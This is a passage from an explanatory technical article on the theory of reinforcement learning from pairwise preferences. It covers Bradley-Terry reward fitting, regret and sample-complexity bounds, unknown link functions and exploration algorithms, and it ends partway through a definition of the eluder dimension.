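# Regret bounds and sample efficiency in reinforcement learning from pairwise preferences, and why RLHF has no general theory

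## What is learned from comparisons, and how is success measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a computer system on people's judgments of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores each thing the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to get high scores. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that formula. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a household robot, and add that a badly chosen formula can lead to behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. RLHF replaces the formula with feedback from people, who most often compare two outputs and say which is better. Theorists study how many of these comparisons a learner needs and how much bad behaviour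 it produces while learning.

### The setting

The theory takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning. At each step the learner is in some state and chooses an action, which helps determine the next state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode lasts H steps, where H is the horizon, and the full record of its states and actions is a trajectory. The RLHF Book (2026), by Nathan Lambert, starts with the example of a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

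The total score of a trajectory is its return. The thermostat's return is Markovian, meaning it is a sum of per-step rewards that each depend only on the current state and action. An essay's quality can rarely be split into such rewards, because a bad last paragraph can spoil everything before it, so its return is usually non-Markovian.

When feedback consists of preferences, the return exists but the learner never sees it. In *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021), the learner picks two policies in every episode and runs both to produce two trajectories. A judge compares the trajectories and returns one bit indicating which is better. The bit carries no information about how much better that trajectory is or which step made the difference.

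A language model fits this scheme in two ways. The state can be the text so far, with the next word fragment as the action and the finished reply as the trajectory. Alternatively, the state can be the prompt and the action the whole reply, so that H is 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that many RLHF methods take this shortcut. It also reproduces a typical comparison, in which a user asked two models who the South African president was. The user preferred the reply that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source over the one that answered "Jacob Zuma". Real interfaces often collect more than one bit per comparison. For example, annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale. But Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course that almost everyone reduces such ratings to a chosen and a rejected reply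 before training, so the one-bit judge is a fair model of the training data.

### Origins

Learning theory first took up comparisons in bandit problems, which have no states. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options and sees a payoff each time. In 2009, Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims, working on search engines, proposed the dueling bandit, a variant in which the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins.

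Preference-based reinforcement learning, which added states, came soon after. Two groups, one around Akrour and one around Cheng, introduced it independently in 2011, and Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to it. Later authors usually cite a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues as the start of RLHF, though that paper still used the older name. In it, people compared short clips of agents playing Atari games, a neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agents trained on the network's predictions. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and the term RLHF came into use in the early 2020s.

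The method had been in use for four years by 2021, but Pacchiano and colleagues, writing that year, could cite only two recent attempts at theoretical guarantees. One, from 2019, had a bound that held only in the limit of many episodes. The other, from 2020, relied on strong assumptions about how consistently preferences order the options.

### From comparisons to a language model

The standard pipeline, which OpenAI's InstructGPT made familiar in 2022, starts with a model that predicts text. Engineers fine-tune it on written demonstrations so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. Annotators then compare pairs of its replies, and the engineers fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices by maximum likelihood. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher on the reward model, minus a penalty for moving away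 from the fine-tuned model. According to Liu and colleagues, comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

As of 2026, RLHF is "just one piece of post-training", as the RLHF Book describes the work that follows initial training on large amounts of text. Another piece is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches or software tests pass (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Preference labels from a stronger model can also replace those from human annotators (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Human comparisons are still used for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity and helpfulness. The order of the stages varies. *What Broke & Why* puts preference tuning before training on verifiable rewards, whereas NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super*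 (2026) ran RLHF last of its three reinforcement learning stages, to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction.

These pipelines collect fewer new human judgments than the name RLHF suggests. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, runs its RLHF stage on an existing public reward model and collects no new labels. It uses the prompts from a well-known set of human comparisons but not the preferences. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge is a large language model that reads two replies, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and then scores and ranks them. Its training uses public human preference data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies such judges by citing evidence that they generalise better than the traditional reward model, which gives each reply a single number and is the kind most of the theory assumes.

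Much less is public about the largest closed models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) states that most providers rely heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they use it. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", but the sentence gives no quantities. Preference data clearly still matter, but in the open recipes a network replaces the human judge during most of the training, so a theorem that assumes one new bit of human feedback per episode describes this training only loosely.

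### The Bradley-Terry model and three replies

To prove anything, a theorist has to say how the judge's bit depends on the hidden return. Nearly all the work starts from a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write s(τ) for the return of trajectory τ, and τ₁ ≻ τ₂ for "the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂". Then

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(s(τ₁) − s(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The link function σ, here the logistic curve, turns a gap in return into a probability. A gap of zero gives one half, and a large gap gives a probability close to one. So the judge makes mistakes, more often when the two trajectories are close in quality. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 100 to every return would not change the probabilities.

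Suppose, for example, that one prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C, with hidden rewards 2, 1 and 0. The judge prefers A to B with probability σ(1) = 0.73, B to C with the same probability, and A to C with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Even the worst reply therefore wins about one in eight comparisons against the best, so a single loss by A to C is only weak evidence that C is better.

The same formula extends to policies. Let s(π) be the average return of the trajectories that policy π produces. Pacchiano and colleagues define the probability that π₁ beats π₂ as σ(s(π₁) − s(π₂)). This is a convention, and it differs slightly from the chance that a reply drawn from π₁ beats one drawn from π₂. For example, a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time has an average reward of 1, so by this definition it beats the policy "always A" with probability 0.27. If the judge instead compares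 replies drawn from the two policies, the probability is 0.31.

### Two ways to count the loss

Regret is the total shortfall of the policies that the learner plays, over T episodes, against the best policy π*. Because the learner plays two policies per episode, both count. Pacchiano and colleagues measure the shortfall in two currencies. Score regret uses the hidden return. For an episode with policies π₁ and π₂ it is

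[2s(π*) − s(π₁) − s(π₂)] / 2,

the average amount by which the pair falls short. Preference regret uses the judge. It is

[P(π* ≻ π₁) + P(π* ≻ π₂) − 1] / 2,

the average excess, above one half, of the probability of losing to the best policy. In the example, a learner that plays B and C has a score regret of (4 − 1 − 0)/2 = 1.5 for that episode. Its preference regret is (0.73 + 0.88 − 1)/2 = 0.31. The other pairs work out as follows.

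| Pair played | Score regret | Preference regret | Chance that the reply named first wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A, B | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| A, C | 1 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| B, B | 1 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| B, C | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| C, C | 2 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Comparing A with itself is the only choice with zero regret, but the judge's answer is then a coin flip, so the learner must incur some regret to gain information. The table also shows that the two measures differ slightly. The pairs (A, C) and (B, B) have equal score regret but unequal preference regret, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so one large gap adds less preference regret than two moderate ones.

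They do agree up to constants, under a condition on the size of the returns. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the return is linear in known features: s(τ) is the inner product of φ(τ), a list of d numbers that describes the whole trajectory, and w*, a list of d weights that the learner does not know. If neither list has length greater than one, then

(score regret) / (2(e + 1)) ≤ preference regret ≤ (score regret) / 2.

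Since 2(e + 1) is about 7.4, preference regret is always between roughly 13% and 50% of score regret. In the example, the ratio is 0.31/1.5, or about 20%.

To prove the inequality, note first that if a policy falls short of the best one by x, its excess probability of losing is (e^x − 1) / (2(e^x + 1)). For x between 0 and 1, the numerator is at least x and the denominator is at most 2(e + 1), which gives the lower bound. Expanding e^x as a series gives the upper bound. Summing over both policies and all episodes completes the proof. The published proof treats only gaps below 1, although lengths of at most one allow gaps of up to 2, as between A and C. The inequality still holds for these larger gaps; at x = 2 the excess is 0.38, which is between the required 0.27 and 1. The same policy is also best under both measures, because σ is increasing and so a policy that maximises the score also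 maximises every win probability.

The size condition matters, however, because a low preference regret is weak evidence of a low score regret when returns are large. If the rewards in the example are multiplied by ten, to 20, 10 and 0, playing B and C has a score regret of 15. The preference regret is only about 0.5, which is near its maximum because both options lose almost every time. For any fixed limit on the gaps, the two regrets still rise and fall together, but the score regret that a given preference regret allows grows roughly in proportion to the limit.

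### What a bound of order √T buys

A learner that played B and C forever would have a score regret of 1.5T, proportional to the number of episodes. Theorists look for algorithms whose regret is at most C√T, up to logarithmic factors, where the constant C depends on the problem and not on T. Dividing by T gives an average loss per episode of at most C/√T, which shrinks to zero as T grows. Suppose the constant is 15. After 100 episodes the bound allows an average loss of 1.5, no better than playing B and C throughout. After 10,000 episodes it allows 0.15, so the learner can have played that pair in at most a tenth of them. After a million the share is at most one in a hundred. The bound on total regret keeps growing, so it guarantees only that mistakes become rare or small, not that they stop.

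Regret suits a system that serves people while it learns. If only the final policy matters, the natural measure is sample complexity, the number of episodes (or data points in a fixed dataset) that a learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best. A regret bound of C√T implies a bound on sample complexity, because a policy picked at random from the T that the learner played has an expected shortfall of at most C/√T. This is at most ε once T reaches (C/ε)². With C = 15 and ε = 0.1, that takes 22,500 episodes, and halving ε quadruples the number.

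Query complexity is the number of comparisons that people must make, counted separately from episodes. In the setting of Pacchiano and colleagues, the two counts are equal because every episode uses exactly one comparison. In language model training they can differ greatly, because a fitted reward model can score any number of new replies without another human judgment. Human judgments are also the expensive part. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away. An algorithm that needs ten times as many episodes but a tenth as many comparisons may well be cheaper.

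## How do comparisons determine a reward?

Fitting a reward to comparisons is an ordinary statistical problem with yes-or-no labels. The learner has n comparisons. In comparison i, a judge saw two trajectories, τᵢ and τᵢ′, and returned yᵢ = 1 if they preferred τᵢ and yᵢ = 0 if they preferred τᵢ′. The learner looks for the reward that makes these labels most probable.

### Maximum likelihood

A candidate reward r implies a gap gᵢ = r(τᵢ) − r(τᵢ′) for each pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the label yᵢ = 1 then has probability σ(gᵢ) and the label yᵢ = 0 has probability 1 − σ(gᵢ). If the labels are independent, their probabilities multiply, and taking logarithms gives

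ℓ(r) = Σᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(gᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(gᵢ)) ].

The maximum likelihood estimate is the candidate with the largest log-likelihood ℓ. Suppose a judge compares replies A and B, whose true rewards are 2 and 1, a hundred times and picks A 73 times. If g is the candidate's reward for A minus its reward for B, then ℓ is 73 log σ(g) + 27 log(1 − σ(g)), and its derivative with respect to g is 73 − 100σ(g). The derivative is zero when σ(g) = 0.73, so the estimated gap is log(73/27) ≈ 0.99, close to the true gap of 1.

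A reward model for text has too many parameters for engineers to maximize ℓ with a formula, so they use gradient ascent. According to Liu and colleagues, engineers often start with a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number.

Because ℓ depends only on differences in reward, the labels determine the reward at best up to an added constant. In language model training, the judge compares replies to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own unknown constant. The comparisons therefore can't determine whether the best reply about poetry is better than the best reply about tax law. This doesn't affect the learner's choice among replies to one prompt, since the constant shifts all their rewards equally.

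Gaps can be recovered only if the comparisons link the items. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for a fixed set of items. If an arrow runs from the loser to the winner of each comparison, it must be possible to get from any item to any other by following the arrows. If the judge compares A only with B and C only with D, nothing relates the two pairs. If A wins every time, ℓ keeps rising as A's reward grows, so there is no finite estimate. In RLHF nearly every reply is new, so a reward model has to rely on features that replies share. Its estimate of a gap is therefore trustworthy only where the training comparisons link similar replies.

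### The error bound for linear rewards

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) made that last point precise. It uses the same linear reward as Pacchiano and colleagues, with d known features φ(τ) and d unknown weights w*. For a language model, the features could be the inputs to its last layer. Zhu and colleagues hold the features fixed, although InstructGPT's engineers trained them along with the weights.

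Write xᵢ = φ(τᵢ) − φ(τᵢ′) for the difference in features and ŵ for the maximum likelihood estimate of the weights. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√( (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨ŵ − w*, xᵢ⟩² ) ≤ C κ √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ),

apart from a small regularisation term in the published version. The left side is the root-mean-square error of the estimated gaps over the pairs in the dataset. If the compared replies never differ in some direction of feature space, errors in that direction add nothing to the left side, so the bound does not limit them. On the right, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, C is a universal constant and κ is the curvature constant, the largest value of one over the slope of the link function. With 10 features, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.036.

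For the logistic curve, one over the slope at a gap g is 2 + e^g + e^(−g). If no gap exceeds R, then κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R). The published lemma puts the largest single reward in the exponent, but a gap can be twice that. The same paper's theorem on rankings uses the doubled value, which is the safer reading. When the judge compares trajectories of H steps, R can grow in proportion to H, in which case κ grows exponentially in H.

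κ enters the proof through the curvature of the log-likelihood. At the true weights w*, the gradient of the average log-likelihood is the average of the n terms (yᵢ − σ(gᵢ))xᵢ. Each term has mean zero, so the gradient there is pure noise, and its size, in a norm matched to the data, is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n). This noise shifts the peak of the likelihood away from w*. The shift is smaller when the log-likelihood curves more sharply, and its curvature in a direction u is (1/n) Σᵢ σ′(gᵢ)⟨u, xᵢ⟩², where σ′ is the slope of the link. Every slope is at least 1/κ, so noise of a given size shifts the peak by at most about 2κ times that size.

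### Near-certain comparisons

The table gives 1/σ′(g), the reciprocal of the slope, for several gaps g. The last column gives the number of comparisons n between the same two replies needed to reduce the standard error of their estimated gap to 0.1, using the textbook approximation 1/√(nσ′(g)) for the standard error.

| Reward gap | Chance that the better reply wins | One over the slope | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
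|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 5.1 | 510 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 9.5 | 950 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

At a gap of 5, the worse reply wins about once in 150 comparisons, and at a gap of 10 about once in 22,000. These numbers nearly match the third column because, for large gaps, one over the slope is roughly the number of comparisons before the worse reply first wins. If a reply has won 50 times out of 50, the gap could be 5, 10 or 100, and the labels give little evidence for one value over another.

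The bound is more pessimistic than the table. It applies the worst κ to every comparison, even if most pairs are close, and its error grows with κ, whereas the standard error for a single pair grows with √κ. In the example with 10 features and C = 1, the bound on the error is 0.18 if gaps never exceed 1 and 5.4 if they can reach 5. The second bound is larger than any gap, so it guarantees nothing. Getting back to 0.18 would take about 870 times as many comparisons by the bound, but about 30 times as many by the standard error.

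Choosing better pairs also reduces the number of comparisons needed. Suppose two replies differ in reward by 10, and other replies are available at every step of 1 between them. Estimating the gap by comparing the two replies directly takes about 2.2 million comparisons for a standard error of 0.1. Comparing neighboring replies instead and adding up the ten estimated gaps takes about 51,000 in total.

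A learner can choose the better of two replies without knowing how large the reward gap between them is. The choice is easiest when one reply is strongly preferred, since a single label is then almost certainly right. The size of the gap matters when the learner has to weigh a sure outcome against a gamble, or a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. Even accurate gaps on the compared pairs don't guarantee a good policy, because the reply with the highest estimated reward may be one for which there is little data. Zhu and colleagues address this by estimating rewards pessimistically.

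### When the link is flat or unknown

All these calculations use the logistic curve. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin assume for their algorithms that the learner knows the link function and that its slope never falls below some positive number. They justify both assumptions with lemmas showing that, without them, the best policy can be impossible to identify, however many comparisons the learner sees.

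Their example of a flat link is a judge who never errs, so the better outcome wins with probability 1 whatever the gap in reward. There are three outcomes: good, middling and bad. The learner can take a safe action, which always leads to the middling outcome, or a gamble, which leads to the good or the bad one with equal chance. The judge's comparisons of single outcomes reveal only their order, so rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit them as well as rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. The safe action is best under the first set, where the gamble is worth −0.25 on average, but the gamble is best under the second, where it is worth 0.25.

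For an unknown link, let the judge err. Good beats middling with probability 0.7, middling beats bad with probability 0.8, and good beats bad with probability 0.903. The logistic curve reproduces all three figures with rewards of 0.85, 0 and −1.39. A different increasing curve, which is straight near zero and flatter beyond a gap of 0.3, reproduces them with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now let the gamble lead to the good outcome with probability 0.61 and to the bad one with probability 0.39. It is worth about −0.02 under the logistic rewards and 0.005 under the others, so the two explanations recommend different actions. (The published proof prints the two odds the other way round, and then both explanations favour the safe action.)

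In this second example, the recommendations conflict only if the chance of the good outcome is between 0.60 and 0.62, and the wrong choice loses very little reward. The lemma rules out exact identification, but it does not show that a slightly wrong link causes a large loss. The flat link is the worse problem, because the wrong choice there loses a sixth of the reward range.

The second example also depends on having only three outcomes. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that richer comparisons can determine the reward without any knowledge of the link. Suppose two rewards, each with its own increasing link, explain the same preferences. Then every gap under one reward is an increasing function m of the corresponding gap under the other. For any three replies, the gap between the first and third is the gap between the first and second plus the gap between the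 second and third. So m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v) for all gaps u and v that occur together. With three outcomes this is a single equation, which a nonlinear m can satisfy. If the data contain a wide enough variety of gaps, including very small ones, m has to be a straight line through zero, and the two rewards agree up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt.

The scale factor does not affect which policy is best, or which policy has the highest reward within a fixed distance of the base model, which is the one Kallus wants to learn. One of his methods tries candidate policies and fits to each the increasing curve that best explains the labels. But if the judge never errs, comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards, however many replies there are, because the judge's answers fit any reward with the right order.

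### Learning from signs alone

Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO*, take another way around the unknown link and never estimate a reward. Their algorithm starts from a policy with d adjustable parameters, θ, and repeats a simple step:

1. Draw a random direction v and form a slightly different policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small number.
2. Run each policy D times, and ask the judge which batch of D trajectories is better on average.
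3. Do this for N pairs of batches and take a majority vote.
4. Move θ a little way along v if the new policy won, and a little way in the opposite direction if it lost.

For small μ, the difference in average return between the two policies is roughly μ times the inner product of v and the gradient of the return, so its sign indicates whether a small step along v raises or lowers the return. A single direction gives a poor estimate of the gradient, but over many random directions the steps add up to movement along it.

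The learner does not need the formula for the link. Zhang and Ying assume that it is smooth, strictly increasing and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero, and that the average return changes smoothly with the parameters. They also assume that the judge's answer depends on the difference between the average returns of the two batches. After T steps, the expected length of the gradient at a policy picked at random from those visited is at most

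√d · Õ( √(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D ), with ε_D = Õ(H/√D),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The slope of the link appears only at zero, because the algorithm always compares a policy with a close variant of itself, so large gaps don't inflate the leading terms as they inflate κ. The last term is an error floor. More steps and more votes leave it unchanged, and halving it takes batches sixteen times as large.

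This theorem does not contradict the lemmas of Wang and colleagues because its judge compares batches of trajectories, while theirs compares single trajectories. In the earlier example of a judge who never errs, if the rewards are 0.5, 0 and −1, a large batch from the gamble averages about −0.25 and loses to a batch from the safe action. If they are 1, 0 and −0.5, it averages about 0.25 and wins. The judge's answers about single trajectories are the same for both sets of rewards, so comparing batches supplies the missing information about the distances between the rewards.

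The difficulty returns with batches of one. In an example from Zhang and Ying, one policy always earns 1. The other earns 2 with probability 0.2 and otherwise takes a bet that pays 5 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The second policy is better on average, earning 1.2, but its trajectories win only 36% of comparisons before a judge who never errs. Collecting more votes makes the majority more likely to favour the worse policy. The problem is milder under the logistic link, but the second policy must still average about 1.28 to win half the time.

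The theorem's guarantee is also weaker than what the lemmas rule out. A small gradient means that the policy is nearly stationary, so small changes to its parameters hardly affect the return, but the policy can still be far from the best one. Zhang and Ying note that a global guarantee would need further conditions, which usually fail for neural networks.

It is doubtful that people could make these comparisons reliably. Judging which of two sets of a hundred essays is better on average is hard, and Zhang and Ying concede that human judges may not aggregate large batches accurately. Their experiments use batches of one and a panel of 101 simulated judges. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they changed the judges' link from logistic to linear. The final return of one of their earlier algorithms, which assumes the logistic link, fell from 1,734 to 1,346, while that of Sign-SZPO fell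 only from 1,589 to 1,542. This is good evidence that Sign-SZPO is robust to a wrong link. The experiment provides little evidence about whether larger batches are needed, because the robot's movements are mostly deterministic and one trajectory is already close to the average.

### Rankings of several replies

Annotators can also rank K replies at once, as they did for InstructGPT. The usual model for such rankings, Plackett-Luce, extends Bradley-Terry. The annotator picks each reply as the best with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, then picks from the remaining replies in the same way until all are ranked. If replies A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability 0.67 and B then beats C with probability 0.73, so the correct ranking has probability 0.49.

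An engineer can maximise the likelihood of the whole ranking or split it into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat these as separate comparisons, as InstructGPT's engineers did. Splitting ignores the dependence between pairs. For example, if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the true weights at the rate 1/√n, where n is now the number of rankings. Splitting works because each pair, taken alone, still follows the Bradley-Terry model.

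Their error bounds make splitting look better, since only the bound for whole rankings grows with K, but they attribute this to a loose proof. As n grows, the likelihood of the whole ranking gives the more precise estimate because it uses the correct joint probability of the labels, so the reason to split is convenience.

How much human effort a ranking saves depends heavily on the model. Under Plackett-Luce, pairs that share no reply are independent, so one ranking of K replies contains K/2 independent comparisons. Wang and colleagues use this to cut the number of queries by a factor of about K, filling the list with copies of the same two trajectories. They point out that this saving may be an artifact of the model, because no real person would rank the copies independently. K is also limited in practice, and Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options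 at a time.

### Differences when scores are available

Engineers sometimes turn numerical scores, from human ratings or an automatic grader, into pairs, even though a difference contains less information than two scores. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked out when this helps. They compare a pointwise method, which fits the scores, with a pairwise method, which fits the differences between scores for the same prompt. Both methods use least squares rather than the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

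The pairwise method helps when scores contain a shift that depends only on the prompt. Suppose a grader gives two replies to an easy prompt 9 and 8, and two replies to a hard one 3 and 2. The pointwise method has to fit the six-point gap between the prompts, and if its function class cannot represent that gap, trying to fit it distorts the estimates of quality. The pairwise method uses only the differences, which are 1 for both prompts, so the shift cancels. Comparisons cannot recover this shift, but the learner does not need it to choose between replies to the same prompt. For finite function classes, Lee and colleagues prove an error bound for the pairwise method that is free of this distortion, and they construct a case in which it finds the best policy with high probability while the pointwise method does not.

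For linear rewards, neither the pointwise nor the pairwise method is always better. If there is no shift and the replies to each prompt rarely differ in the feature that matters, differences contain little signal, and absolute scores are more informative. In synthetic tests without a shift, the pointwise method had lower regret in every instance where the data contained any informative pairs. As the shift increased, the pairwise method became the better one.

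Lee and colleagues also tested both methods on a language model's replies to 1,000 prompts, which three public reward models scored. With at least 64 scored replies per prompt, the pairwise method had significantly lower regret for all three reward models. At 512 replies, its regret was 10% to 24% lower. A human annotator would score far fewer replies per prompt, so the result applies mainly to automatic graders. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the logistic loss that most reward models use.

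## How can a learner explore with comparisons alone and keep regret near √T?

Reward fitting uses a given set of comparisons, but a learner that acts while it learns also chooses what the judge compares. Regret counts the shortfall of both policies it runs, so the learner must try policies that might beat the one it currently rates best without running bad ones for many episodes.

### Two trajectories to pay for, one difference to learn from

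For numerical rewards, a standard proof shows that regret can stay near √T. Suppose the learner picks one option per episode, and the option's reward is linear in a list x of d known features. The learner keeps a matrix V, which starts as the identity and grows by xxᵀ whenever it tries an option with features x. Its uncertainty about an option is u(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x), which is small if the features of earlier options had large components in the direction of x. Each episode's regret is at most a slowly growing factor times u(x), and over T episodes the squares u(x)² add up to only about d log T. For example, with a single feature that always equals 1, V equals t at the start of episode t, so u² is 1/t, and these squares add up to about 9.8 over 10,000 episodes.

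Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that this proof fails for comparisons. The judge's answer depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' features, x₁ − x₂, so V grows by (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂)ᵀ. But each trajectory adds separately to the learner's regret, so the proof needs the sum of u(x₁)² + u(x₂)² to grow slowly.

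Their counterexample is an environment without randomness, where each policy always produces the same trajectory. A learner that does well there ends up running the best policy twice in nearly every episode. The two trajectories are then identical, so their difference is zero and V stops growing. If this happens from the start in the one-feature example, V stays at 1 and every episode adds 2, so the total after 10,000 episodes is 20,000 instead of 9.8. The fault lies in the proof, because the learner's actual regret is zero.

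Their own algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible dynamics and rewards, given the data so far. In each episode it draws two models from this distribution, computes the best policy for each, and runs both for the judge to compare. This is a form of Thompson sampling, in which a learner acts as if a randomly drawn model were true. The draws differ widely at first, so the learner explores, but they become nearly the same as data accumulates.

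Novoseller and colleagues analyse it by dividing the squared expected regret of an episode by the information the episode gives about which policy is best. If this ratio never exceeds Γ, the regret over N episodes is at most √(ΓNE), where E is the entropy of the learner's initial beliefs about which policy is best. This holds because the learner cannot gain more information than it lacked at the start. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, there are at most A^(SH) deterministic policies, so E is at most SH log A. In the limit, Γ is at most SA/2. Adding the regret of the two policies gives a bound of S√(2AT log A), where T is the total number of steps.

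This was the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning, but it is narrow. It holds only in the limit, because the proof treats the dynamics as already learned, and it averages over a prior distribution of environments. It also assumes a linear link, under which the probability of winning is one half plus a multiple of the gap in return. The algorithm compared well with a learner that saw the true rewards in three small simulated tasks, but for those tests the researchers narrowed the distribution from the proof because the original led to too much exploration.

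### Comparing the two most uncertain candidates

Pacchiano and colleagues overcame the obstacle by choosing the pair so that uncertainty about the difference limits the regret of both policies. Their first algorithm assumes known dynamics, meaning that the learner knows the probability of each next state. It can then calculate φ(π), the average features of the trajectories that a policy π produces. Write u(π, π′) for the uncertainty √(xᵀV⁻¹x) about the difference x = φ(π) − φ(π′). Each episode has four steps:

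1. Fit the reward weights to all earlier comparisons by maximum likelihood. Around this estimate, draw a confidence set that contains the true weights with high probability. Its radius γ, measured with V, is of order κ√d, plus terms that depend on the size of the returns.
2. Keep every policy that may still be the best. A policy π stays if, against every rival π′, its estimated advantage plus the margin γu(π, π′) is at least zero.
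3. Among the policies that remain, pick the two with the largest u(π, π′).
4. Run both, ask the judge which trajectory is better, and add the new difference to V.

Take again the replies A, B and C with rewards 2, 1 and 0, treating each as a policy. Suppose that after some comparisons the learner estimates A's lead over B as 0.9 with a margin of error of 1.2, B's lead over C as 1.1 with a margin of 0.8, and A's lead over C as 2.0 with a margin of 1.0. The learner drops C because A's lead over it exceeds the margin. It keeps B because A's lead over B is still within the margin, so it compares A with B again. Once that margin falls below the estimated lead, the learner drops B too. From then on it compares A with itself, which has zero regret.

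The judge sees two sampled trajectories, but regret depends on the policies' average features. The learner therefore keeps one matrix for the sampled differences, which determines how accurate the weights are, and another for the average differences, which it uses in steps 2 and 3. A concentration argument shows that the two matrices give similar measures of uncertainty. Accounting for the gap between them adds a term of order BW√d to γ, where B is the largest norm of a trajectory's feature vector and W is the largest norm of the weight vector.

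### Adding up the uncertainties

The proof bounds the regret of each episode separately. Suppose the learner plays π₁ and π₂, and let u(π, π′) denote the uncertainty about a pair of policies. The shortfall of π₁ against the best policy π* is the estimated gap between them plus the error in that estimate. The error is at most γu(π*, π₁) because the true weights lie in the confidence set. The estimated gap is also at most γu(π*, π₁), because otherwise the learner would have dropped π₁ in step 2. So the shortfall is at most 2γu(π*, π₁).

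The best policy, π*, is among the candidates because its true advantage over any other policy is never negative and the margin covers the error. The learner picked the most uncertain pair of candidates, so u(π*, π₁) and u(π*, π₂) are both at most u. The episode's regret is the average of the two policies' shortfalls and is at most 2γu.

V now grows by the same difference that appears in u, so the standard sum works again. Each episode multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + u². Over T episodes the determinant can grow only to about T^d, so the squares u² add up to at most about d log T. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total regret is at most about 2γ√(dT log T). In the earlier counterexample, where the learner runs the best policy twice, u is zero and the episode adds nothing.

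With γ written out, the bound for known dynamics is

regret ≤ Õ( (κ + BW) d√T + W√(κBdT) ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms. One factor √d comes from the width of the confidence set and another from the number of directions to explore. κ is the price of near-certain comparisons. The horizon does not appear, but B and κ can both grow with it. No algorithm can beat order d√T on every linear bandit problem, so the dependence on d and T is nearly the best possible. (This form follows from the theorem itself. The paper's abstract prints different factors, and a remark after the theorem leaves out the term in κ.)

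The theorem's constants are large. With 10 features, B = W = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, it bounds average regret at about 18 per episode after a million episodes, even though no policy's regret can exceed 2 per episode. The bound drops below 2 only after more than 150 million episodes. It shows how regret scales but doesn't predict how much data a real system needs.

If the learner doesn't know the dynamics, it estimates them by counting transitions. It gives each state-action pair a bonus that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits. These bonuses widen the margins in step 2 and steer the choice in step 3 toward policies that visit unfamiliar states. The bound becomes

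regret ≤ Õ( κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2) S√(AdT) ).

The first term is the regret from learning the reward, and the other two are the regret from learning the dynamics. The bound grows with the number of states S, so it is useless when states are images or texts. Text generation avoids this problem because its dynamics are known. The next state is the text so far plus the chosen word fragment.

### The eluder dimension

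The sum of squared uncertainties depends on linearity, because with d features a new comparison can surprise the learner in only d directions. In 2013 Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced a measure that replaces d for other function classes. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) applied it to preference-based reinforcement learning.

Fix a threshold α. A new item x is independent of earlier items x₁, …, xₙ if two functions in the class nearly agree on the earlier items, with

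√( Σᵢ (f₁(xᵢ) − f₂(xᵢ))² ) ≤ α,

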